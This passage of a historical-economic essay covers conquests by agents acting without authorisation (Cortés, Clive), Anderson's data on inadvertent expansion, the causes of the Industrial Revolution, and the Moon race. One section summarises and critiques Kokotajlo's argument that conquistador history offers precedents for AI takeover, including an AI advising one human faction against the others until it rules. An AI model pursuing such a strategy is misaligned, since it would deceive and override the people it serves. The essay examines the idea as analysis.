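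In the tournament model, the effect of more intelligence depends on who has it. If better engineers halve both rulers' unit costs, from 1 to 0.5, total effort doubles to 100 and weapons improve faster, but each ruler still expects 25 because his opponent has improved as much as he has. If only one ruler gets better engineers and his unit cost falls to 0.25, the other expects only 4, like China's weaker neighbour, and may give up. If he does, the first ruler wins the prize, but the contest that was improving everyone's weapons ends.

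The model counts only the costs that fall on the ruler. European kings were raised to seek glory in war, and those of the major states risked little if they lost. Their subjects paid the taxes and suffered most of the deaths, and Hoffman thinks the damage from war outweighed the growth in military productivity. This is a continent-wide principal-agent problem. If kings had shared their subjects' interests, they would probably have fought less, and Europe might not have gained its lead in guns.

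## Conquests that governments had not ordered: Mexico and Bengal

The kings in Hoffman's tournament chose their own wars, but some of the largest overseas conquests were begun by an officer or trader who had no permission to conquer and whose superiors were an ocean away. Conflicting interests often keep societies small, as when lineages refuse to pay for a canal or governors keep the taxes they collect. In Mexico and Bengal they had the opposite effect, because men who put their own interests before those of their superiors brought millions of people under European rule.

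### Cortés and the governor of Cuba

In 1518 Diego Velázquez, the Spanish governor of Cuba, chose Hernán Cortés to lead an expedition to the coast of Mexico, with authority to explore and trade but not to settle. Velázquez soon came to distrust him and cancelled the appointment. Cortés sailed anyway in February 1519, with about 500 men. His men founded a town, Veracruz, whose council declared that he answered only to the king. Cortés then destroyed his ships so that nobody could turn back.

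Cortés's disobedience gave him a strong reason to conquer. He faced arrest if he came home with only a little gold, but the king might forgive him if he gave him an empire. His men lived on shares of whatever they took, so many of them also had reason to go on.

In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who was by then in the Aztec capital, the island city of Tenochtitlan. Cortés claimed to be holding its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage, though historians doubt that he seized him as early as he said. Cortés left a garrison behind, marched to the coast with 266 Spaniards and attacked Narváez at night. Seventeen Spaniards died. Most of Narváez's men then joined Cortés, who promised them riches, so Velázquez's attempt to stop the expedition more than doubled its size.

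While Cortés was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled on the night of 30 June. Estimates of their losses range from 400 to 1,000 men, and many of their indigenous allies died too. Cortés returned with a much larger allied army and besieged the city in May 1521. It fell on 13 August. In October 1522 the king, Charles V, made him captain-general of the country he had conquered without permission.

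### Tlaxcala's war

About 1,000 Spaniards took part in the siege, alongside between 50,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. Even if there were only 50,000 allies, only about one soldier in 50 was Spanish.

The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that no ally mattered more to the Spaniards than Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the surrounding Aztec empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for 18 days in September 1519 and killed about a fifth of them. Then they made peace, presumably because they thought the Spaniards could be useful. They supplied food, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Tlaxcala also took the Spaniards in when they fled from Tenochtitlan, and could probably have ended the conquest by turning them away.

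The two sides expected different things from victory. Mesoamerican conquerors usually demanded tribute and left local rulers, religions and markets alone, whereas Spain was starting to impose much more direct control. The Tlaxcalans still kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, as a recognised "Indian Republic", and fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the south-western United States.

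Many historians now give Cortés's indigenous allies the leading part. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires. Stefan Rinke, who wrote one of the books, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Matthew Restall, who wrote another, has argued elsewhere that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital. According to the history site Not Even Past, he also thinks they instigated the massacre of lords at Cholula, a city on the way, although Cortés described the massacre to the king as his own measure against treachery. HistoryNet reports that Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" and thinks he merely survived a civil war among indigenous peoples.

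The allies' accounts need as much caution as those of Cortés, because both were asking the crown for rewards. Carballo describes a Tlaxcalan history, presented to the Spanish king, whose pictures show local people giving the newcomers turkeys at their first meeting, where other sources record a battle. A map by the Otomi, who guarded Tlaxcala's northern border, shows Spaniards on horseback beheading people. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, but 1,000 Spaniards would have had little chance of taking the city alone.

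Smallpox also helped them, and it probably came with the fleet that Velázquez had sent to arrest Cortés. It spread through central Mexico in the autumn of 1520 and seems to have killed Moctezuma's successor. Cortés had won his allies and first entered the capital a year earlier, so the epidemic cannot explain either. It may well explain why the city could not hold out in 1521, though it killed his allies too.

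### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo groups Cortés with two other conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its ruler. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group can occasionally take over a large region with a tiny share of its resources, little knowledge of it and only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. The conquerors did not need to be united either, since Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves while they were still subduing Peru.

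Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were only part of the explanation. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He suggests they lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spaniards had acquired through practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, whereas the people they attacked were facing such an enemy for the first time. If he is right, an AI system might not need miraculous technology to take power. It could advise one human faction against the others and become the real ruler by the end.

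The thought experiment does not isolate cunning, because the 500 warriors would also have lacked other advantages the Spaniards had. They would have belonged to a local people, so neighbouring peoples would have feared them. No ships would have brought them more men, horses and gunpowder, which the Spaniards received even during the siege.

Kokotajlo also claims that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against their few great successes. There were more than he allows:

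- In 1528 Narváez, the man sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico.
- Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, set out in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire. Dyck describes how his expedition crossed the snowbound Andes at a terrible cost in lives, only to find that another Spaniard had already founded Quito.
- The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than 30 years.
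- Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, and Portugal never managed to close the Red Sea to its rivals.

These failures suggest when such conquests are possible, though they do not refute the claim that they occasionally are. The Spaniards won quickly where they found an empire with a ruler they could capture and rivals or subjects who wanted him gone. The Incas had just fought a civil war. In Yucatán, where the Maya lived in many small states, the Spaniards took almost 20 years to gain control of the north, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697. A big, well-organised empire with disloyal subjects may have been easier to take than a patchwork of villages, because whoever seized the centre inherited a system for collecting tribute.

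Some readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He added a caveat that such takeovers might require a period of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply is that no plague helped Albuquerque. But his case is only partly comparable, because Albuquerque wanted ports rather than empires, and Portugal's ships gave him a great advantage at sea.

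The work on indigenous allies raises a harder problem for Kokotajlo. If the Tlaxcalans and others did most of the fighting, then a huge coalition defeated the Aztecs, not a small force, and a small group within that coalition ended up in charge. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the quarrelling Spaniards off against one another. Part of the answer may be that Cortés and Velázquez both appealed to the same king, so the men on the losing side could join the winner without becoming traitors. Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan had no common superior, so their disputes were much harder to settle than those among the Spaniards.

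### A trading company acquires Bengal

The English East India Company received a royal monopoly on England's trade with Asia in 1600. Its shareholders wanted dividends, and its directors in London generally resisted conquest, because forts and soldiers were expensive. But a letter took about six months to reach Bengal, so the directors waited a year or more for a reply.

The Company paid a new clerk £5 a year. To make up for the low salary, it let employees trade within Asia on their own account. A clerk who survived the climate could come home rich, and his fortune depended mostly on his own business rather than the Company's.

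In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in a dispute over its fortifications and privileges. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive to recover it and allowed him to look for allies among the nawab's enemies. Clive soon retook Calcutta, then joined a plot by Bengali bankers and courtiers to replace the nawab. At Plassey in June 1757 he had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but one of the plotters, the general Mir Jafar, kept much of the nawab's army out of the fight. Mir Jafar became nawab and gave Clive £234,000. The directors heard of the battle only months later, so they had no chance to forbid any of this.

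Private trade led to the next war. The Mughal emperor, Bengal's nominal overlord, had exempted the Company's trade from duties, and its employees claimed the same exemption for their own trade in salt and tobacco. Local merchants, who had to pay, could not compete. Mir Qasim, whom the Company's officials had made nawab in place of Mir Jafar in 1760, protested and then abolished the duties for everyone. This cost the Company nothing, but its employees lost their advantage, and the officials in Calcutta demanded that he tax Indian merchants again. War broke out in 1763. In October 1764 the Company's army defeated Mir Qasim and his allies, including the emperor, at Buxar. The emperor then granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, with a population of at least 20 million.

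A committee of the House of Commons later found that the Company's servants had taken more than £2 million in presents from Bengal's rulers between 1757 and 1765. An example with invented figures shows why such men might start wars that their employer would refuse. A war costs the Company £1 million and has a one-in-four chance of winning a province worth £3 million, so the Company loses £250,000 on average. The official who starts the war receives £200,000 in presents if it succeeds and loses a career worth £20,000 if it fails, so he gains £35,000 on average.

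If ten officials start such wars, the Company can expect to spend £10 million and win two or three provinces worth £7.5 million in total, so its shareholders get poorer even as its territory grows. The directors will still keep every province, because by the time they hear about a victory the money has been spent and the province is worth having. A war is worth starting for the Company only if the chance of success is above one in three, but for the official a chance above one in 11 is enough. Officials therefore have a reason to start wars with odds between those two figures, even though such wars lose the Company money on average.

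### What private trade built and what it cost

Employees who put their own business first also built much of the Company's trade. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman traced more than 4,500 of the Company's voyages between 1601 and 1833. The directors wanted ships to sail out, load and come home, but captains trading for themselves often stayed to sail between Asian ports. Some deliberately missed the winds for the voyage home to trade for another season. Their detours created a single network of ports that would otherwise have had little contact.

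Erikson developed the argument in her book *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014). Captains with their own money at stake had a reason to look for new markets, and they passed on what they learned to other captains. The directors in London, whose information was months out of date, could not have planned such a network.

This is good evidence of how the network grew, but weaker evidence that private trade made the Company larger than it would otherwise have been. Captains may have had more freedom in years when trade was growing anyway. The Dutch East India Company banned most private trade, yet it was the larger of the two for much of the seventeenth century.

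The conquest of Bengal mainly harmed people who had no say in it. Officials used the Company's soldiers and legal privileges to force down the prices they paid to weavers and to push out competing merchants. When the rains failed in 1769, a famine followed, but the Company kept collecting taxes and gave little relief. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought a third of the inhabitants had died, yet he reported that the Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. Some historians now think his estimate was much too high, though the deaths probably still exceeded a million.

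Even the shareholders gained less than they had hoped. Clive had forecast a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year from Bengal, and the shareholders voted themselves higher dividends based on such forecasts. But military spending used up much of the money. When a banking crisis struck London in 1772, the Company could not pay its debts. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and placed it under closer supervision. Members of Parliament also investigated Clive's fortune but ended by praising his services to the country.

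In 1784 Parliament went further and declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the Company's territory kept growing.

### How often did this happen?

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson (2024) studied how often great powers acquired territory in this way. He calls expansion inadvertent when people on the edge of a state or empire plan it and carry it out without authorisation from leaders in the capital. Those leaders must then decide whether to keep the territory.

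He identified 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure and meant to keep it. He could establish who had ordered the acquisition in 251 of them, and in 55 of those 251, or 22 per cent, no leader in the capital had authorised it beforehand. Britain accounts for 20 of the unauthorised cases and France for 19. The unauthorised cases include Singapore, Tahiti and Tashkent, and also the Maratha Empire, Sind and the Punjab, which Britain conquered while the Company still governed British possessions in India.

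Anderson treats the first step as a principal-agent problem, which requires that agents know things their superiors do not and that the two want different things. A frontier officer worries about a hostile neighbouring ruler, while ministers also have to think about the budget and the other great powers. Ministers struggled to select obedient officers because they had too many remote posts to fill, to punish disobedient ones because the public often treated a disobedient conqueror as a hero, and to watch them all closely because messages were slow. In 1852, sending a letter from London to Burma and getting a reply took about four months. Shortly before his agent invaded Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary complained, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph."

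The records support him. The table, based on the figures in *Inadvertent Expansion*, compares territories that had a station on the global telegraph network when a great power took them with territories that had none:

| Telegraph station in the territory | Acquisitions | Without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| No | 120 | 45 (38%) |
| Yes | 131 | 10 (8%) |

The telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places first, so the difference might have another cause. When Anderson allowed for the date, the distance from the capital and several other factors, the difference shrank from 30 to 23 percentage points.

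Once an agent had taken a territory, his superiors usually found it hard to give back. They had already paid for the conquest, the public supported the men who had carried it out, and withdrawal looked humiliating. When Nicholas I of Russia learned that an explorer had annexed the Amur Basin without permission, he declared that the Russian flag must never come down where it had once flown.

Leaders were most likely to refuse a territory when keeping it risked serious conflict or economic isolation. In 1873 a French officer seized Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, and the French government gave it back because it feared how Germany and Britain would react. Ten years later another officer seized it again, and the government, seeing less danger, kept it. Anderson also describes the German adventurer Carl Peters, who claimed land in East Africa twice. Bismarck accepted the first claims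 in 1885, but Germany gave up the later ones in 1890 to avoid a quarrel with Britain. Across the whole dataset, 9 per cent of risky acquisitions had begun without authorisation, compared with 32 per cent of safer ones. This second pattern is less secure, because it is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the many cases in sub-Saharan Africa.

The data include only expansion that succeeded. Historians seldom notice a captain who claims an island and is ordered home, so the figures cannot show how often disobedience succeeded. Leaders also had reasons to hide their loss of control, which would make the 22 per cent figure too low. But a minister who had hinted that he wanted a conquest might later blame the man on the spot, and a historian could then wrongly count it as unordered, which would make the figure too high.

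### Expansion without coordination

The telegraph gives some support to the view that intelligence sets the limit, because it was an invention that eased a principal-agent problem by giving governments more control over their agents' conquests. But most governments kept conquering territory. Leaders had authorised the capture of 121 of the 131 territories that great powers took when a telegraph station was already there.

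Other kinds of intelligence would have helped less. Better judgement of the odds would have stopped the officials in the example from starting hopeless wars, but not wars that made them money at the Company's expense. An abler agent may also be harder to control. Russian officers in Central Asia strongly influenced decisions in St Petersburg because they were the government's only source of information about the frontier. In 1890, when Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue them. Greater intelligence might have helped ministers see through such tactics, but it would also have helped agents find better ones.

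Even these conquests required some coordination. Clive's soldiers obeyed him, and Cortés held together an alliance of peoples who distrusted one another. But the conquerors did not agree with the people in whose name they acted, and this disagreement made the conquests more likely. If Velázquez had been able to control Cortés, Spain would probably have conquered Mexico later, and if the directors had been able to control Clive, the Company would probably have ruled much less of India in 1765. Conflicting interests within the Company strongly affected who profited from its territory and who starved, but they were not what limited the territory's size. Expansion can therefore happen without agreement between conquerors and those they represent.

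## The Industrial Revolution: knowledge, war and slavery

Since 1800, the world's population has risen from about 1 billion to more than 8 billion. By the usual estimates, average income per head has risen about fourteenfold, so people now produce more than a hundred times as much in total. Conquest is a poor explanation for this growth, because taking income from one country and giving it to another doesn't raise the average of the two. When the East India Company took over Bengal's taxes, for example, its own territory grew, but the world had no more people or wealth than before.

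Earlier inventions had made life better for a while, but growth always stopped. According to the Nobel Prize's popular account of the 2025 economics award, sustained growth began with the Industrial Revolution, which started in Britain a little more than two centuries ago. Some economic historians attribute the change to advances in knowledge. Others point to Europe's rival states, Britain's navy or slavery.

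### Mokyr on useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr received half of that award "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*). He thinks growth lasted because scholars and craftsmen began to learn from one another. His idea of useful knowledge includes both knowing why something works and knowing how to do it. A dyer may know how to make a red that doesn't fade, but not why the recipe works. If she runs out of an ingredient, she can only try substitutes at random. A chemist who understands the reaction can tell her which substitutes are worth trying, and can learn from her failures where the theory is wrong.

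The steam engine drew on both kinds of knowledge. In the seventeenth century, experimenters in Italy and Germany showed that air has weight and can drive a piston into a vacuum. In 1690 Denis Papin, a French Protestant working in Germany, described how condensing steam could create the vacuum. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had a working engine by 1712, though nobody knows how much he had heard of Papin's work. Mokyr, in *The Holy Land of Industrialism*, concludes from such cases that the Industrial Revolution was a European phenomenon led by Britain.

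Sharing discoveries is a collective action problem, because everyone benefits from a published method but its discoverer could have kept it secret. European scholars partly solved this without force, by giving credit to whoever published first and expecting authors to explain their methods so that others could repeat the experiments. Scholars who wanted a reputation therefore had a reason to share what they knew and to be careful. Books, lectures and letters then carried some of this knowledge into workshops.

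Robert Allen has a different explanation. He argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines. Meisenzahl and Mokyr reply that high wages may explain why inventors tried to save labour, but not why they had more and more knowledge to work with.

### Where English industry grew

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, studied why the textile industry moved to the north of England between the 1760s and the 1830s, although the south had been richer. They think it moved because the north had more people who could build and repair machines. James Watt wrote that the main obstacle to building his steam engines was "always smith-work". Early spinning machines had so many small gears and rollers that insurers listed them as "clockmaker's work". In 1799 the owners of one mill insured their clockmaker's work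 for £950 and the equipment that supplied the power for £350.

Nobody had counted England's mechanics in the eighteenth century, so the researchers used the 1851 census, which recorded people's ages and occupations. They measured each county's skills around the late 1790s by the share of men over sixty born there who were mechanics or toolmakers, since most men of that age had begun their apprenticeships by then. Together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets, this share explained about 70 per cent of the variation across 41 counties in the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831.

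For a given access to markets, the results amount roughly to

Textile share ∝ Skill² × Wage⁻⁶

A county with 10 per cent more mechanics than another would have a textile share about 21 per cent larger, and one with wages 10 per cent higher would have a share about 44 per cent smaller. In the mid-eighteenth century Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry but had few mechanics. By 1851 Gloucestershire was a backwater and the industry had moved to the factories of West Yorkshire.

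Literacy, the number of local banks and the distance to coal did not help predict where textiles grew. Coal did matter for metalworking, and counties near coal also had more mechanics, probably because cheap heat had let generations of smiths learn their trade. As a check, Kelly and colleagues looked at shoemaking, woodworking and other trades that had hardly mechanised, and found that the number of mechanics had no effect there, as would be expected if mechanics mattered because of their skill with machines.

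Factories might have attracted mechanics, rather than the other way round. To address this, the researchers used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees were low where many masters competed for apprentices, and they predicted the later number of mechanics. When the researchers used only the differences in skill that the fees predicted, the estimated effect of skill was somewhat larger but less precise.

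*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum, argues that this may not solve the problem, because trade or good institutions could have brought a county both more watchmakers and more textiles. This is a fair objection, but Birmingham, Liverpool and Sheffield had been centres of skilled metalwork since the late sixteenth century, before Britain had much trade across the Atlantic, so trade cannot have created all of their skill. The essay's other main objection is that comparing English counties can show why mills went to Lancashire, but not why they appeared in England before France. This is harder to answer, and it also makes the comparison a weak test of Allen's theory, which compares Britain with other countries.

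### Skill and intelligence

The mechanics' skill was collective knowledge. Masters passed it on to apprentices at the workbench, and no apprentice could have worked it out alone. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* gives no direct measure of individual intelligence, but the pattern is hard to explain by a rise in it. Industry changed places within two generations, and it left the better-paid counties of the south, where people presumably ate better. Nobody suggests that the people of Gloucestershire had become less clever. Schooling didn't drive the change either. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during the first Industrial Revolution* reports that counties with more steam engines per person had more highly skilled mechanical workers, but no better literacy or school enrolment. (The engines may of course have created some of the demand for these workers.)

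Clever inventors in France lacked such workers, which held back their inventions. Around 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder, which lets a machinist cut metal precisely. He did so about forty years before the engineers in Britain and America who made the device famous, but nobody in France developed it further.

Hausmann and colleagues would look for a binding constraint by asking what people were bidding for. In Britain, employers were bidding for mechanics. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton industry had taken many of London's best clockmakers. That year Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, begged him to lend one man for nine days, but Rennie had nobody to spare. The shortage was worse in France, where highly skilled workers earned considerably more than in England, and some of England's best artisans went to work there. An inventor with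 a good design needed someone who could file a gear, and might have had little use for another inventor.

Individual ability may still have played some part. According to *The Last Crusade*, the same three researchers argued in 2014 that British workers were better fed than French ones, which made them stronger and smarter. Smarter apprentices would presumably have learned faster. But an apprentice's ability made more difference where he had a skilled master to teach him, and England had more skilled masters.

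### How a divided Europe protected ideas

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel traces the Industrial Revolution to the fall of the western Roman Empire. When a Chinese dynasty fell, a new one usually reunited the country, but nobody reunited Europe after Rome. Scheidel calls this the most important precondition for modern economic growth.

He argues that Europe's conservative rulers and churchmen could not act together to suppress new ideas. He puts more weight on this than on rival states forcing one another to innovate, as the rulers in Hoffman's tournament did. Europe's rulers and churchmen were no more tolerant than those elsewhere, but a writer whom one government banned could often publish under another. In 1638, while Galileo was under house arrest near Florence, a printer in Leiden published his last great book on physics.

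A simple calculation shows why division could matter so much. Suppose every ruler has a 90 per cent chance of suppressing a new idea in his own territory. If there are n states and each ruler decides independently, the idea survives somewhere with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Independent states | Chance that the idea survives somewhere |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |

The figures are invented, but they show that the rulers of a divided continent can be just as repressive as an emperor and still fail to suppress an idea. The rulers must decide independently, because if all twenty follow the instructions of one church, the idea's chance of survival falls back to 10 per cent. An idea that survives in Leiden is also of little use in Manchester unless people there can read about it. Scheidel therefore thinks that Europe benefited from being politically divided while sharing much of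 its culture.

A reviewer in the American magazine Reason asks why growth took so long if division was the key. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the first cotton mills. Scheidel answers that the sixteenth-century Reformation weakened the Catholic Church's ability to enforce its views across borders. In terms of the calculation, Europe's rulers had been divided for centuries but only then began to decide separately what to suppress. This is a good answer, but it leaves another two and a half centuries to explain. It also suggests that division was at most a necessary condition for growth. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, describes the tradition that Scheidel's book continues as taking the same view.

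Nobody can measure what a reunited Europe would have lost, because such a Europe is hard to imagine in detail. Koyama explains that Scheidel accepts only counterfactuals that require small changes to history, and looks for moments when an empire might have returned. The best chance was in the sixth century, when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered Italy and North Africa, but plague and invasions soon undid his work. These exercises show that Europe was likely to stay divided, but not that an empire would have prevented industrialisation. China under the Song dynasty, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, was far larger than any European kingdom and extremely inventive, although it too had powerful rivals on its borders.

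Fighting helped to keep Europe divided, although protecting ideas does not require it. Whenever a ruler came close to dominating the continent, as Louis XIV and Napoleon did, the others formed an alliance against him. In Scheidel's theory, small states therefore survived through war. The innovation came from people who could move, publish and trade between those states.

### Markets won at sea

Britain and France fought seven major wars between 1689 and 1815. Historians who stress naval power argue that these wars secured sea routes, colonies and customers for British merchants. Around 1800, Britain's cotton industry exported more than half of its output and imported all of its raw cotton. *The Last Crusade* summarises the argument of the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson that this trade came first and skill followed. The trade in slaves and cotton brought money and raw materials to ports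 such as Liverpool, and the industries that grew around them needed artisans.

The navy also trained some of the mechanics directly. Kelly and colleagues mention that it bought navigational instruments, huge iron anchors and cannon, while the colonies bought nails and tools. *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2022) credits much of Britain's success with new machines to its many watchmakers and makers of instruments for navigation and surveying. So some of the skill later used to build spinning machines came from demand that war and empire had helped create.

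If Britain had lost these wars, its share of world trade would surely have been smaller. But the customers would still have existed, and French or Dutch merchants would have sold to them. Naval victory therefore explains Britain's lead better than it explains the growth of the world economy as a whole. The wars were also expensive, and some of the money the government borrowed for them might otherwise have paid for canals or mills.

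No estimate isolates the effect of the navy, but economists have estimated the gains from trade. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) cites an estimate that opening up to foreign trade, after being almost closed to it, increased welfare in nineteenth-century Japan by at most 9 per cent. Britain depended more on imports than Japan did, since it couldn't grow cotton, and the figure leaves out anything people learned through trade. Even so, the estimate suggests that losing some foreign markets would have made Britain somewhat poorer without stopping its growth.

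### What slavery contributed

British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that the profits of this trade and of the plantations paid for British industry. Others have replied that the profits were too small. By conventional estimates, the slave trade earned about 0.5 per cent of Britain's national income. Barbara Solow put the profits of slaveholding at about 5 per cent. Other historians thought Britain made nothing from its plantations.

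Heblich and colleagues compared places within England and Wales. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it paid £20 million in compensation to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The slaveholders' compensation claims record how many people each of them held and where they lived. The researchers divided England and Wales into 849 hexagons of 200 square kilometres each and found that places with more slaveholding had more factories and fewer farm workers.

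This correlation could mean that industrial places had more money to invest in plantations. To test this, the researchers used differences in slaveholding that were due to luck with the weather. When the wind was poor, a slave ship took longer to cross the Atlantic, water ran out and disease spread. Ten more days at sea meant about eight more deaths on a ship carrying 350 captives. The traders, who made their money by selling survivors, lost part of their investment and were more likely to leave the business. More than a third of the owners whose ships had relatively few deaths continued after five voyages, compared with less than a fifth of the others.

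The researchers then used family trees to trace where the traders' ancestors had lived, because relatives there often invested in the same business. They compared places with lucky traders to places with unlucky ones. Property values in the two groups had not differed significantly before Britain entered the slave trade. By the 1830s, the places with lucky traders had more slaveholders and more industry. Doubling the number of enslaved people claimed by a place's residents raised the share of workers in manufacturing by about 17 percentage points. Places that had been home to traders' families but had no slaveholders in 1833 showed little effect, which supports the idea that slaveholding wealth itself caused the difference.

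These comparisons don't measure the effect on the whole country, since a mill built near Liverpool might otherwise have been built somewhere else. Heblich and colleagues therefore built an economic model in which slavery gives investors another way to earn money, part of which they reinvest in local factories. In the model, slavery raised national income in 1833 by about 3.5 per cent, or 1 to 4 per cent under other assumptions. Income per head was growing by only 0.3 per cent a year at the time, so 3.5 per cent equalled about twelve years of growth. The model also estimates that slavery raised income by more than 40 per cent in the places most involved in it and lowered income slightly in those little involved. These figures don't include what the enslaved people lost.

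The national estimate depends more on the model than on the weather data. The researchers consider it plausible because the plantations brought in a similar share, 3.6 per cent, of all income from capital and land, though that total excludes wages. The estimate also leaves out some ways slavery could have helped British industry. Because the model keeps prices fixed, it does not include the benefit of cheaper cotton, which in the nineteenth century came mostly from enslaved people in the United States. Berg and Hudson, quoted in a critical *Book review* by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, consider many of slavery's effects impossible to measure. They argue that most historians have underestimated slavery, but they don't claim that it caused the Industrial Revolution or that British capitalism needed it. Heblich and colleagues likewise conclude that slavery mattered but was not essential.

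### Growth without slavery, and growth without knowledge

If the estimate of 3.5 per cent is roughly right, Britain without slavery would have reached its actual 1833 income in about 1845. Its industry would have been spread differently across the country and its investors would have been poorer, but it would probably still have industrialised. Comparisons with other countries also suggest that slavery did not decide whether a country industrialised. Portugal entered the Atlantic slave trade before Britain and carried more people, yet it industrialised late. Belgium and Switzerland industrialised early without colonies. However, they could copy British machines, and their mills also used cotton picked by slaves, so they are better evidence about how countries followed Britain than about how the first country industrialised.

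Slavery's contribution in the model came through capital, and capital alone could not have produced what happened afterwards. In a standard simplified model of an economy,

y = A × k^(1/3)

where y is income per head, k is the amount of capital per head and A is how productively people use it. If A stays the same, doubling capital raises income by only 26 per cent, because the second loom adds less than the first when there is one weaver. To raise income fourteenfold, capital per head would have to rise by a factor of 14³, or 2,744. Nothing like this has happened, so most of the growth must have come from a rise in A. Seizing land or people can add to k for the country that does the seizing, but it doesn't teach anyone to make steel.

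A reflects more than knowledge. It also rises when laws improve or workers move to better jobs, and economists usually calculate it as whatever is left after counting everything else. Capital can raise it too, since mechanics learned by working on the machines that investors paid for. By the 1820s, demand for textile machinery had made Manchester the world's centre for machine tools. But it is hard to see how A could have kept rising for two centuries if people had stopped learning new techniques.

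Nobody has produced an estimate for mechanical skill like the one for slavery. The county study shows that fewer mechanics in Lancashire would have meant fewer mills there, but perhaps more in Cheshire. The history of France suggests that fewer mechanics everywhere would have delayed the machines, though we don't know by how long.

The Industrial Revolution is therefore good evidence for the first view if intelligence means collective knowledge, but weak evidence if it means individual ability. A lack of useful knowledge had kept people poor for thousands of years, and once knowledge began to accumulate steadily, population and output grew far beyond anything conquest had achieved. More able individuals might have started this growth sooner, but able people had lived under every earlier empire without starting sustained growth.

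The rival view keeps some force because knowledge needed protection and people needed reasons to share it. As in Turchin's theory of competition between societies, competition between English counties replaced one way of doing things with a more successful one, but it did so without war. Yorkshire's manufacturers sold cheaper cloth than Gloucestershire's, and many of the losers moved or changed their trade. This happened under a government that kept the roads open and protected the mills. After English textile workers began smashing the new machines in 1811, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop them.

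## Space: the Moon race and models of interstellar settlement

The American Apollo programme landed twelve astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Nobody then travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than 50 years. Technical knowledge kept growing in that time, so a lack of it can't explain why people stopped going.

### A race that Kennedy thought he could win

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, President John F. Kennedy at first put off a decision on a Moon landing because it might cost more than $20 billion. He returned to the idea a week later, when the cost had not fallen but the United States was suffering a second public humiliation, the failure of an American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

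In *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson (1961) replied eight days later in *Evaluation of Space Program* that a Moon landing, perhaps in 1966 or 1967, was the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, the country's leading rocket engineer, saw "an excellent chance" of landing there first (*Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, 1961). Neither side yet had a big enough rocket, so the Soviet lead would matter less.

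In November 1962 Kennedy met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss whether to ask Congress for extra money. On a tape released by the JFK Library (2001), Kennedy argues that NASA should concentrate on landing on the Moon before the Soviet Union. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* recounts that he remarked at this meeting, "I am not that interested in space." Webb wanted a broader programme. In a letter to Kennedy nine days later, he called research a cornerstone of the national effort (NASA, 1962), and the talk of extra money for an earlier landing stopped. Money for the race therefore also funded a good deal of science that Kennedy had not made a priority.

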